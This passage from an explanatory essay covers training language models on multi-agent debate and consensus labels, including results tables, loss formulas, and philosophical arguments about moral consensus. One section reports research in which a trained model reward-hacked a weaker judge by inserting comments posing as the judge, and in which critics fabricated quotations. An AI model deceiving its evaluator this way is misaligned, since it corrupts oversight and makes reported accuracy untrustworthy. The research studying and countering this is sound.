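More than half of the total gain of 10.7 points came from copying GPT-4. Texts written after discussion added about 1 point to the gain from the teachers' opening answers, and Chen and colleagues note that these texts also increase the amount of training data. The structure of the discussion added another 1.4 points. The discussion was useful, but the student gained much more from having a stronger teacher, which a model that debates with copies of itself doesn't have.

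The student also scored far below the three-teacher discussion it learned from, which averaged 79.2 per cent. But the student ran on a much smaller model and generated 217 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, compared with about 970 for the three teachers together.

A distilled model can still give varied answers. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each GSM8K question and took the most common one, which raised accuracy by 4.4 points for the original Mistral model, 11.2 points for a student of GPT-4 alone and 15.2 points for the MAGDi student. Voting helps only if the samples differ, so the students' answers must still have varied. The MAGDi student learned from every correct answer given by three different models, whereas the single model in *Multiagent Finetuning* trained on debates among copies of itself.

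Mixture-of-Agents Alignment, which Wang and others introduced in 2025, extends the idea to open-ended instructions. Several open models each write a response, another model merges the responses into one text, and a smaller model trains on the merged text. Because the merging model replaces the vote, a point that only one model made can end up in the training data. However, the main tests use other models to judge which responses are better, so they provide weaker evidence of correctness than a mathematics test.

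### What a gain on mathematics shows about the consensus label

A model's score can rise after training even if the model learned nothing from the content of the labels. Srivastava and colleagues found that training on GSM8K raised Qwen-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, by 3.4 points, and five of the six models improved. Labels such as "24" or "595" contain no information about everyday life, so the model must have changed how it answers. It may reason more carefully, or it may only follow the required layout more reliably, which the training also rewarded. Some of the gain on mathematics could have the same cause. Srivastava and colleagues' comparisons don't include a run that rewarded layout and brevity but ignored the vote, which would help to separate these effects.

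Debate also seems to improve the labels more in mathematics than elsewhere. When two copies of Qwen-1.5B debated GSM-Plus problems with the original prompt, they changed a wrong answer to a right one 861 times and a right answer to a wrong one 194 times, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the ratio was 1.9 to 1. In a debate among three copies on CommonsenseQA, with the newer prompt, it was 1.7 to 1. This is probably because agents can check a calculation more easily than an everyday explanation. For Qwen-14B on CommonsenseQA, the changes almost cancelled out, with 85 corrections and 84 new mistakes.

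Wrong labels also do unusually little harm in mathematics. The consensus of Qwen-1.5B agents was right on only 53 per cent of the GSM-Plus test problems. If it was about as accurate on the training problems, nearly half of the labels were wrong, but the best run still raised the model's accuracy from 42 to 56 per cent. One likely reason is that wrong answers to word problems are often scattered, so the wrong labels don't teach any single rule. GRPO limits the damage further because when none of the model's new answers matches a wrong label, they all get the same score for agreement with the vote, and the label has no effect.

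A yes-or-no question has neither protection. It has only one possible wrong answer, so the model will usually give that answer in at least some of its attempts, and a wrong label will reward each of those attempts.

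## Preference and reinforcement learning from debate: experiments with checkable questions

A debate produces both winning and losing answers, but supervised fine-tuning ignores the losing ones. Samanta and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from training on both. Their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), uses the results of the same kind of debate to train models in four ways: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, and the preference methods DPO and KTO. Differences in performance should therefore come mostly from the training method.

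### Two measures of consistency

MACA is meant to make a model agree with itself more often, as well as to make it more accurate. Samanta and colleagues measure agreement in two ways. For a model that answers alone, they sample t answers to the same question and count the number k that match the most common one:

s = k / t

For a debate among M agents, they count the number m whose final answer is the most common one:

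d = m / M

If 12 of 20 samples give the answer "300 miles", s is 0.6. As t grows, s approaches the probability that the model gives its most likely answer. Samanta and colleagues sample fairly randomly, at a temperature of 1, because a model that always chose its most probable next word would be almost perfectly consistent anyway. With three agents, d can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Neither formula measures whether the answers are right, but Samanta and colleagues regard consistency as a sign of good reasoning, and it correlates strongly with accuracy on their mathematics problems.

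### Four ways to train on one debate

In one debate problem, a flight leaves at 8 pm. The passengers should check in two hours early, and driving and parking take an hour, so they must leave home by 5 pm. In the final round, agents 1 and 2 answered 9 pm because they had added the travel time to the departure time. Agent 3 answered 5 pm and pointed out their mistake. Agent 1 had originally answered 7 pm, but moved further from the correct answer after reading agent 2's response.

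The consensus label is therefore 9 pm. MACA treats the solutions of agents 1 and 2 as majority traces, written y⁺, and agent 3's correct solution as a minority trace, y⁻. Each training method has its own loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. In the formulas below, x is the prompt, which includes the other agents' earlier answers. π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y in response to x, and E is an average over the training data.

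**Supervised fine-tuning** uses only the majority traces:

L = −E log π(y⁺ | x)

The loss falls as these traces become more probable. In the example, the model practises writing the two 9 pm solutions.

**GRPO** uses new answers that the model writes during training:

L = −E [(r(y) − r̄) log π(y | x)] + λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

The reward r(y) is 1 if the new answer y ends in 9 pm and 0 otherwise, and r̄ is the average reward for the group of new answers. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes drift from the starting model π₀.

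The two preference methods measure how far training has changed the probability of a trace. Let

h(y) = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

which is positive if the trace has become more probable than it was in the starting model and negative if it has become less probable.

**DPO** compares a majority trace with a minority trace:

L = −E log σ(β [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)])

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1 here, sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. Before training, both h values are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the gap between them grows to 20, the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on this gap, so DPO can lower it by making agent 3's solution much less probable, even if the 9 pm solutions become no more probable.

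**KTO** scores the two kinds of trace separately:

L = −λ₊ E log σ(β h(y⁺)) − λ₋ E log σ(−β h(y⁻))

Here the first term decreases only if a majority trace itself becomes more probable. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ stop the majority traces from dominating simply because there are more of them.

The training records fit these formulas. DPO made the rejected traces less probable, and KTO also made the preferred traces more probable. Samanta and colleagues conclude that training works mainly by discouraging minority answers.

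In the airport example, this means discouraging the only correct solution. They report that trained models can still get such cases right, probably because most of the other examples favour correct answers. In a sample of 742 problems, 68.0 per cent of majority answers were correct, compared with 28.1 per cent of minority answers. The gap was smaller when they sorted answers by the model's own confidence, with 51.5 per cent of high-confidence and 33.2 per cent of low-confidence answers correct. Voting therefore separated correct from incorrect answers better, although more than a quarter of the answers rejected by vote were correct.

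### What the models gained

Samanta and colleagues used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen-2B, Llama-3B, Phi-4B and Llama-8B. Three copies of a model debated for two rounds, with each answer capped at 256 tokens. They ran the models at reduced numerical precision to save memory, and trained and tested each one separately on MATH, GSM8K and MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. The scores after training are averages of three runs.

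| Accuracy (per cent) | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B on MATH, in debate | 32.8 | 34.1 | 45.9 | 53.9 | 59.7 |
| Llama-8B on MATH, alone | 22.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Llama-8B on GSM8K, in debate | 74.0 | 66.3 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Llama-8B on GSM8K, alone | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 77.4 |
| Average of four models on three datasets, alone | 32.7 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 46.6 |

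After DPO, Llama-8B alone solved more MATH problems than three copies of the original model had solved by debating. Distillation is meant to achieve this, but DPO did so in only 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen-2B and Phi-4B never did as well alone as their original versions had in debate, whichever training method Samanta and colleagues used.

Imitating majority traces achieved very little. In 10 of the 12 cases it changed the model's score by less than 2.5 points, but it cut Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by almost 16 points. Wrong consensus labels don't seem to explain that loss, because Llama-8B's score fell just as far, to 40.2 per cent, when Samanta and colleagues used correct answers to choose the texts for imitation. This supports Srivastava and colleagues' view that the weakness lies in copying particular texts, whether or not they are right.

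The two projects had different results for the best alternative. GRPO beat DPO in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, but DPO usually did better here. Phi-4B was an exception. Neither preference method improved its solo accuracy on MATH or MathQA, but GRPO raised its MathQA score from 34.9 to 45.5 per cent. The best method probably depends on the model and the details of training.

Repeating the cycle added little, as in the earlier experiments. Across the four models on MATH and GSM8K, average solo accuracy rose from 37.3 to 51.0 per cent after the first cycle of debate and DPO, then to 51.4 per cent after the second and 51.8 per cent after the third. It didn't fall with repetition, whereas the single model's accuracy did in *Multiagent Finetuning*.

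### Consensus labels and correct labels

Samanta and colleagues compared training on consensus labels with training on correct answers, for each model and training method on MATH and GSM8K, and found little difference overall. For models that answered alone, consensus labels gave the higher score in 17 of 32 comparisons, although correct answers ought to work better if consensus labels are often wrong.

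Some of those wins are weak evidence about the quality of the labels. With KTO, training on correct labels cut Llama-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.3 to 27.3 per cent, while training on consensus labels raised it to 66.3 per cent. More accurate labels are unlikely to do such damage by themselves, so the training was probably unstable. With GRPO, where the label directly determines the reward, correct labels did better in 6 of 8 comparisons, by up to 7.7 points.

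The results may be similar partly because a model learns some of the same things from both kinds of label. An answer that runs out of space before reaching a conclusion matches neither the consensus nor the known answer, so training on either label discourages it. A model can therefore learn to finish its answers even from a wrong label. This part of the benefit would carry over to moral questions, but the model would not learn from it which moral answers are right.

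### TTRL and ScPO: votes without discussion

Srivastava and colleagues did not test training on votes without discussion, but two other methods train this way. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and others introduced in 2025, uses GRPO to reward a model for matching the majority of its own independent answers. Self-consistency preference optimization (ScPO), by Prasad and others, uses DPO on preferences that also come from independent votes.

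Samanta and colleagues made simplified versions of both methods, using the vote on the agents' opening answers. Their version of ScPO doesn't weight the training pairs. They then compared the solo accuracy of models trained with these versions to that of models trained with DPO on the debate results.

| Accuracy alone (per cent) | Before | TTRL version | ScPO version | DPO on debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
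| Qwen-2B, MATH | 9.4 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 40.2 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 39.8 | 45.9 | 39.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 36.0 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 26.4 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 72.8 | 50.5 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 76.4 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 67.8 | 54.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

The scores before training differ from those in the main results. Llama-8B, for instance, starts at 36.0 per cent on MATH instead of 22.9. Samanta and colleagues don't explain why, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be mixed.

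The comparison with the ScPO version is more informative, because it uses the same training method as DPO on debates. DPO on debates did better in all eight cases, by 7.6 points on average. The TTRL version was less predictable. It did slightly better than DPO on debates with Qwen-2B, but it reduced the accuracy of both Llama models on GSM8K. It also needed 2.2 to 7.7 hours of processor time, compared with 0.7 to 1.7 hours for DPO on debates, because GRPO generates new answers throughout training.

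These results favour discussion, but each debate produced six answers, while the vote without discussion used only three. A vote among six independent answers would have been a fairer comparison.

The advantage could also come from two features of the debate data, the revised answers used as training texts and the other agents' opening answers included in the prompts. Another experiment removed the other agents' answers from the DPO prompts. Average solo accuracy was almost the same without them (51.9 per cent) as with them (51.5 per cent). However, the trained agents revised their answers better in a debate if their training prompts had included one another's answers. For a model that will answer alone, the benefit therefore seems to come from the revised texts and the labels rather than from reading the discussion.

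### How much of the gain comes from finishing on time

Some of the models' original scores are too low to reflect their ability. Samanta and colleagues tested models trained on mathematics on two further sets of multiple-choice questions. Qwen-2B originally scored 0.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, where random guessing would score about 25 per cent. It originally scored 3.8 per cent on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, where guessing would score about 20 per cent.

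The scores were so low because the program often found no answer to mark. It accepted only final answers written in a box, and many responses reached the 256-token limit before giving one. On CommonsenseQA, the limit cut off 74.8 per cent of Qwen-2B's responses. Training can raise such a score by teaching the model to write briefly and use the box. Samanta and colleagues present Qwen-2B's gain of 16.3 points on GPQA as strong generalisation, but it raised the score only to 16.7 per cent, which is below the score for guessing.

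The limit also affects the measure of consistency, s. With a single sample, any readable answer agrees with itself, so s mainly measures how often the model produces a readable answer. With larger samples, s also measures agreement, but unfinished answers still lower it.

In reply, Samanta and colleagues point to tests in which they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and saw no responses cut off. But the models were still trained on debates with the shorter limit. The scores below all come from models running at the reduced precision used in training.

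| | 256 tokens, before and after training | 2,048 tokens, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B on MATH | 11.6 → 26.8 | 38.9 → 45.2 |
| Qwen-2B on GSM8K | 25.9 → 52.7 | 48.9 → 71.3 |
| Llama-3B on MathQA | 29.1 → 45.8 | 45.8 → 60.8 |

The gains persisted, and the trained models' responses were 22 to 36 per cent shorter. But for Qwen-2B on MATH, the gain shrank from 15.2 to 6.3 points, and letting the untrained model write longer responses helped far more than training it under the length limit. Samanta and colleagues suggest that training on full-length debates would have produced larger gains, but they didn't test this.

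Results at an intermediate limit of 512 tokens were also mixed. Qwen-2B kept most of its gains in mathematics after training on all three datasets. Llama-3B's gain on MATH fell from 21.2 to 6.4 points, and its 10.8-point gain on GSM8K disappeared.

Samanta and colleagues make the stronger claim that 69 to 100 per cent of the improvement comes from better reasoning. They estimate how much the original model would have gained by finishing all its responses, subtract that from the total gain and attribute the rest to reasoning. For Qwen-2B on MATH, they estimate that finishing every response would have added nothing. This is hard to reconcile with their own longer test, in which the untrained model's accuracy more than tripled.

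The remainder that they call reasoning also includes better layout. Qwen-2B's score on CommonsenseQA rose by 59.6 points, and they attribute 18.6 of these to finishing and the remaining 41.0 to reasoning. A separate analysis, using a program that also accepted answers such as "The answer is A", attributes 38.2 points of the same gain to layout. If the effects of finishing and layout don't overlap, they account for all but 2.8 points. They may well overlap, so reasoning could have contributed more than that, but probably much less than 41 points.

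The tests with longer answers are therefore better evidence for MACA than its headline gains. They show real improvements of about 6 to 22 points on the three combinations in the table. Larger models might gain less if they rarely reach the length limit and rarely ignore a required format.

### Adding known answers and stronger teachers

Developers with an answer key can use it to decide which side of a debate the model should prefer. Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025), in *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, did this with a student model, Mistral-7B, that debated three much stronger teachers: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. After each round, a program compared every answer with the correct one. Agents that were wrong wrote a reflection on their mistake and received feedback from the agents that were right. The next round's prompt contained all of this. Debates lasted up to four rounds.

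Zhou and colleagues turn these records into what they call preference trees. The root of each tree is the prompt for one round, including the earlier answers, reflections and feedback, and its two branches are a correct and an incorrect response. The student first learns to imitate correct responses to the bare question, then trains with DPO on the trees. The DPO loss is the same as MACA's except for the choice of y⁺ and y⁻. For the airport problem, agent 3's solution would be preferred and the 9 pm solutions rejected.

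The student's average score across MATH and three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used knowledge test, rose from 24.0 to 38.2 per cent. Copying Claude 3.5 alone raised it to 35.2 per cent, so most of the gain didn't require a debate. Imitating correct debate answers raised it to 36.0 per cent, and the preference trees added the last 2.2 points. The trees helped most in physics, adding 5.5 points, but the score on MATH fell slightly.

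Chen and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with MAGDi, where access to stronger models mattered more than the structure of their discussion. But when Zhou and colleagues reran MAGDi on their own debates, it scored 27.2 per cent, lower than imitation of any single teacher, although it had beaten imitation of GPT-4 in its original experiments.

A model can also use known answers to learn from its own disagreements, without a stronger teacher. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, proposed a method with four steps:

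1. The model writes eight answers to a mathematics question and gets a reward of +1 for each correct one and −1 for each incorrect one.
2. A program chooses two of the answers, either at random or by taking one example each of the most common and second most common answers.
3. The model reads both and writes four or eight new answers, which get rewards in the same way.
4. Training uses the first and second sets of answers together.

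When the program pairs the two most common answers, it shuffles their order. Otherwise the model could learn to pick whichever position usually holds the more common answer, instead of comparing the reasoning.

Liu and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on the same questions without the self-debate, averaging accuracy over four sets of competition problems. With the two most common answers as the pair, Qwen3-8B improved from 52.7 to 56.3 per cent when answering alone, and from 53.6 to 61.6 per cent when five copies debated. Two smaller models gained 1.3 and 1.5 points when answering alone. The second-round answers also give the model more material to train on, which may explain some of the difference.

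After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B was slightly less accurate with debate than with a simple vote among its opening answers. After self-debate training, it was 4.9 points more accurate with debate than with the vote. This suggests that training can improve a model's ability to choose between conflicting arguments, an ability that the simpler models of debate leave out.

Liu and colleagues add this ability to the theory in *Debate or Vote*, where discussion doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the correct answer. In their version, each agent also makes a private critique of the answers it reads. If p is its belief in the correct answer after one round, then under the theory's conditions the expected belief after the next is

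p + δ / (S + C),

where δ measures how much the critique favours the truth, S is the strength of the agent's existing beliefs and C is the weight of the new evidence. When δ is positive, belief in the correct answer rises, but by less each round because S keeps growing.

The agents' answers also become more alike as they read one another. If the correlation between any two votes is ρ, then N votes carry only about as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five votes with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. This would explain why debate often stops helping after a round or two.

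This method needs the answer key. If the rewards came from a consensus label instead, the model would often see the two most common answers side by side and get a reward for choosing the more common one. It could earn that reward by learning to recognise popular answers, without learning to find mistakes in the reasoning.

### Letting a judge decide

Adversarial debate is another source of labels when there is no answer key, and it allows a minority position to win. However, the debaters may learn to persuade the judge by means other than being right.

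Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this risk with competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge, which they kept fixed during training. In the version without debate, the trained model wrote a solution and the judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of verdicts in its favour.

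Accuracy improved at first, but then the model learned to deceive the judge, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, a failure known as reward hacking. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the model's solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic.

The debate version adds a critic, played by the same model with a different prompt. The critic argues against the solution before the judge decides, and its reward is 1 minus the solver's. With the critic, the judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for training on known answers.

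The critic didn't become reliably truthful, though. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues imposed limits of up to 150 words. With an even weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was criticising. Kenton and colleagues also note that in concurrent experiments by Wells and others, critics increasingly exploited the judge even as the solver's accuracy rose.

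MACA is less exposed to this kind of manipulation because it fixes the consensus labels before each training cycle, so the model can't get a better label by flattering or misleading anyone. But a wrong consensus label stays wrong however good the opposing argument is, whereas a judge could in principle have accepted agent 3's explanation in the airport debate.

Whether a judge accepts a solution depends on more than the quality of the explanation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how accurately judges marked solutions to programming and logic problems, without training any model on the verdicts. They compared debates between a solver and a critic to arguments from the solver alone. The critic raised the judge's accuracy score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, mostly by helping the judge reject wrong solutions.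 It made no significant difference in the other two pairs.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often with a critic than without one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. But if both conditions are generally necessary, a judge that is another copy of the debating model would probably gain little from the critic.

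Both experiments used known answers to check the judge. Kenton and colleagues could see that their model was deceiving the judge because accuracy fell as the reward rose. If they had asked whether a man should break his promise to a friend, they could have measured only the reward, and its rise would have looked like progress. They warn that when a question has no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering.

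## What agreement can show about a moral question

A developer who trains a model on consensus labels for moral questions needs a justification that doesn't depend on checking the labels. Samanta and colleagues offer one in the introduction to their paper on MACA. They write that when the truth is ambiguous, "majority reasoning provides a normative anchor", while minority views add necessary variation. They don't apply the claim to ethics, but if it is true, it matters most on questions that have no answer key.

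Samanta and colleagues argue, roughly, that without an answer key nobody can mark a piece of reasoning as right or wrong, but one can still compare it with other reasoning about the same question. In a debate, each agent sees alternatives to its own reasoning, and they take an answer that persists as a sign of stronger reasoning. The majority's reasoning then serves as the standard, and the minority's gives the model examples of what falls short. They accept that the method needs fairly competent models to begin with and may amplify those models' biases.

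"Ambiguous" could mean that a question has a true answer nobody can check, or that it has no single true answer. An unlabelled mathematics problem is ambiguous only in the first sense. Some moral questions may be ambiguous in the second sense, and then the majority answer cannot show what is true, however carefully the agents reasoned.

### The research behind the "normative anchor"

Samanta and colleagues cite four works for this claim, three of them from social psychology. The fourth, by Condorcet, is the only one that gives a reason to think the majority is right, and it assumes that a correct answer exists and that voters err independently.

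Leon Festinger's theory of social comparison (1954) fits the agents' situation quite well. According to *Social Comparison Processes*, he held that people want to evaluate their opinions, and compare themselves with others when they have no objective means of doing so. This describes what people do, but it doesn't show that the comparison makes their opinions more accurate. Festinger also thought that pressure towards uniformity grows as the opinion becomes more important and the group more attractive.

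The other two works are about minorities. *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990) describes an early experiment on minority influence, in which two members of a group of six insisted that blue slides were green. The other four then called the slides green 8.42 per cent of the time, but the two had no influence when they were inconsistent. A consistent minority can therefore influence others even when it is plainly wrong.

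Charlan Nemeth's theory, in the 1986 paper that Samanta and colleagues cite, concerns the quality of people's thinking. She argued that people who disagree with a majority re-examine the question from the majority's point of view, whereas a dissenting minority prompts them to consider it from several. In Nemeth and colleagues' first memory experiment to test this, 66 students heard three lists of words and wrote down the first category they noticed, which was fruit. After each list, some learned that one person in their group of four had noticed birds first, and others that three had. When the students later tried to recall all 42 words, those who had repeatedly met a dissenting minority remembered 60 per cent, those who had repeatedly met a dissenting majority remembered 39 per cent, and a control group given no such information remembered 48 per cent. When students heard about the disagreement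 only once, it made no significant difference whether the dissenters were a minority or a majority.

Recalling words is very different from deciding whether to break a promise, and language models may not respond to dissent as students do. Still, these results support keeping dissenters in the discussion more than treating the majority as an anchor. MACA lets the agents read dissenting answers while they debate. But preference training then makes the dissenting traces less probable, and a model that answers alone sees no dissenting answers from other agents.

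### Agreement as evidence of moral truth

A better defence of the consensus label would be that agreement is evidence of moral truth. Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, examines the old argument that widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists. He reaches no firm conclusion about God, but he explains when agreement counts as evidence. We can infer that an answer is right from its popularity only if its being right is part of the best explanation for that popularity. If ten people work out a sum separately and all get 138, the best explanation is probably that the answer is 138. But if nine of them copied the tenth, the copying explains the agreement, and the nine copied answers add no evidence.

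When three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a unanimous answer is right 77 per cent of the time. That falls to 60 per cent if two of them copy the third. If their training makes them say "yes" to every question of a certain type, their agreement on such a question is no evidence that the answer is right.

Kelly gives two reasons for taking others' beliefs seriously. Other people may have evidence we lack, and they may have read the evidence we share more accurately. John Stuart Mill thought other people's opinions were only "second-hand evidence", and that a thinker should look for the reasons behind them. Kelly replies that thinkers make mistakes, so it is still useful to know what others concluded from the same reasons.

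Neither of Kelly's reasons has much force among copies of one model. The copies have no separate evidence and tend to share their misjudgements, although one may catch another's slip or mention a point that the others left out. Kelly says that a belief held from every actual perspective cannot be due to one person's idiosyncrasy. Three copies are one perspective sampled three times, so their agreement makes a fluke less likely but does nothing to rule out an idiosyncrasy of the model. After a cycle of consensus training, their agreement is even weaker evidence, because the developers have trained the copies to agree.

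The blog post *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (Vridar, 2025) quotes a stricter test from the philosopher Aviezer Tucker. A reliable consensus must be uncoerced, and the group must be varied and large, because a small group can never be varied enough to exclude hidden biases. Three copies of one model fail this test because they are too similar and too few.

Agreement can be evidence of moral truth only if there are moral truths. Moral realists believe that moral truths exist and don't depend on what anyone thinks. Some realists, including Michael Smith and Michael Huemer, cite the history of moral opinion in support. Over the centuries, people have come to agree that slavery is wrong, for example, and these realists think the best explanation is that people discovered something true.

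In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan grants for the sake of argument that moral opinion has converged, but argues that this supports moral realism only if people changed their minds for the right reasons. They would have to encounter a sound argument, recognise that it was sound and accept its conclusion for that reason. People also change their minds because a speaker is skilled or because they are afraid to stand out. Hassan cites an experiment by M. A. Sherif in which a spot of light seemed to move in a dark room. People at first saw very different movements, but their judgements converged when they had to describe what they saw to a group. In other cases of convergence, the people who disagreed were in no position to object.

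Language-model agents have similar failings, such as giving way to another agent that is confident but wrong. Srivastava and colleagues had an answer key, so they could tell when an agent switched from a right answer to a wrong one. On the promise question, which has no answer key, they would have seen only that agent 2 changed its answer.

Some philosophers take agreement as evidence against moral realism, the view that moral facts are independent of our minds. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, argues that realism is false because it would lead us to expect much more moral disagreement than we find. Most critics of realism have instead appealed to disagreement, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that philosophers have also used disagreement to defend realism. A developer who treats a consensus label as probably true has therefore already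 taken a side in this dispute.

If agreement is evidence, verdicts alone could be enough as training data. They would have to come from models with different training that answered before reading one another's answers, and the data would need to record how many agreed. If the models discussed the question, developers would also need their reasons, to judge whether a model changed its mind because of a sound argument.

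### Agreement among the people affected

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998) holds that a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone it concerns could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, which is roughly a discussion where they test the reasons for and against it. On this view, it matters who the voters are, not whether they are independent or usually right. For a norm about breaking promises, they would include the friend, the sister and, since a norm governs a general practice, anyone else who makes promises or relies on them. Three copies of a language model are not among these people, and a broken promise to help someone move house would not affect them.

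Developers could ask one agent to speak for the friend and another for the sister, but Habermas's criticism of Kant also applies here. He says Kant tacitly assumed that each person could imagine himself in everyone else's situation. Habermas thinks this is not enough when people no longer have similar interests and ways of life, and that each of them must test the norm from his own understanding of himself and the world. An agent that plays the friend does the kind of imagining that Habermas wanted to replace with a real discussion.

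The best counterargument is that the agents may be able to work out what people would accept if they had time for a fair discussion. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* quotes an earlier version of the principle that supports this, under which valid norms are those that meet, or "could" meet, with the approval of everyone affected. Using the agents this way is reasonable, but it makes the consensus label a prediction about people. Developers would have to compare that prediction with what people do accept, rather than rely on a vote among the agents that made it.

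Training data that met Habermas's standard would contain proposed norms instead of verdicts on single cases. Each norm would come with the objections that the people affected raised and the wording they all finally accepted. Even a 2 to 1 vote among those people wouldn't qualify, because one of them still objects.

### Terms that people with different beliefs can accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens who will never share a religion or a moral philosophy can still live under institutions they all regard as fair. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons from their own outlook. He contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. The related idea of public reason is roughly that a government should be able to justify its rules on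 grounds that people with different outlooks can accept.

Suppose a hospital proposes to ask every patient on admission whether they want to hear bad news at once. One person might support this rule because she thinks patients have a right to decide, another because it prevents avoidable distress, and a third because his religion teaches that people should have the chance to prepare for death. They could all accept the rule and still disagree about whether a doctor was wrong to wait a day before telling a patient who had never been asked.

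A consensus label differs from Rawls's overlapping consensus in several ways. It needs only a majority, so it can leave out one of the three outlooks. The agents' reasons don't affect the label, whereas Rawls expected people to reach the same principles from different starting points. If three copies of a model give the same answer for the same reason, the group has only one outlook, so there are no different outlooks to overlap. Rawls was also concerned with constitutions and basic questions of justice, so his theory offers little guidance on whether someone should keep a promise to a friend.

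Developers could give each agent a different outlook and keep only the proposals that all of them accept. Training the agents to negotiate would be closer to this than having them vote. This approach might produce good suggestions, but one model's version of a religion may leave out what its followers care about most, and those followers would still have to accept the terms themselves. The training data would need to include the terms and the reasons that people with each outlook have for accepting them. The terms alone would not be enough, because they would look the same whether people thought them fair or were only waiting for a better chance.

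### Dissent and moral understanding

Many philosophers give agreement very little weight of its own. Kelly observes that philosophers don't cite opinion surveys when they argue, and that Western philosophy could be said to begin with Socrates' refusal to accept a view just because most Athenians held it. The realists' argument from history is also a reason for caution. If Huemer is right that mainstream opinion about slavery, torture and women's suffrage was wrong for centuries, a majority vote at the time would have produced wrong labels on all three. The abolitionists' arguments would have entered the training data as minority traces, and preference training would have taught a model to avoid them.

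Passing on a moral verdict without its reasons may be a problem even when the verdict is correct. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of moral testimony, which means accepting a moral claim because someone else has made it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys several explanations of why this might be wrong: there may be no moral knowledge to pass on, testimony may be unable to transmit it, people may have an obligation to use their own moral understanding, or relying on others may harm their character.

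*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* describes Hills's view that moral understanding consists of the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) compares lacking this understanding to knowing a physics formula without understanding why it adds at a certain point instead of subtracting. Someone who has learned only that the man should go to the hospital might not know whether the answer would change if the appointment were a routine check.

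As *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* explains, Hills thinks that a virtuous person is her own moral compass and doesn't merely have access to one. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* adds an objection that Kant's followers might raise, that people who do the right thing only because someone told them to are not acting from duty. These objections apply most directly to users who take a model's verdict on trust. Developers can test a model for the abilities on Hills's list without settling the separate dispute over whether a model can understand anything.

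Philosophy, et cetera's *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) agrees with Hills that testimony gives us knowledge at best, not understanding, but sensibly denies that we would do better to ignore a reliable source. Someone with an hour to decide may be wise to ask a person whose judgement they have good reason to trust. But this reply assumes that the source is reliable, and developers cannot check whether consensus labels on contested questions are reliable.

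*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects instead that Hills leaves out the importance of first-personal experience. If some moral understanding comes from being let down by a friend or waiting for a diagnosis, a transcript of models' discussion may not be enough to teach it.

On any of these views, the training data should include both reasons and the disagreement. It would present Agent 3's reasoning as a serious position and note that the agents disagreed about whether the friend's reliance on the promise outweighs the sister's need, without labeling either side as a rejected answer.

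### A verdict or a skill

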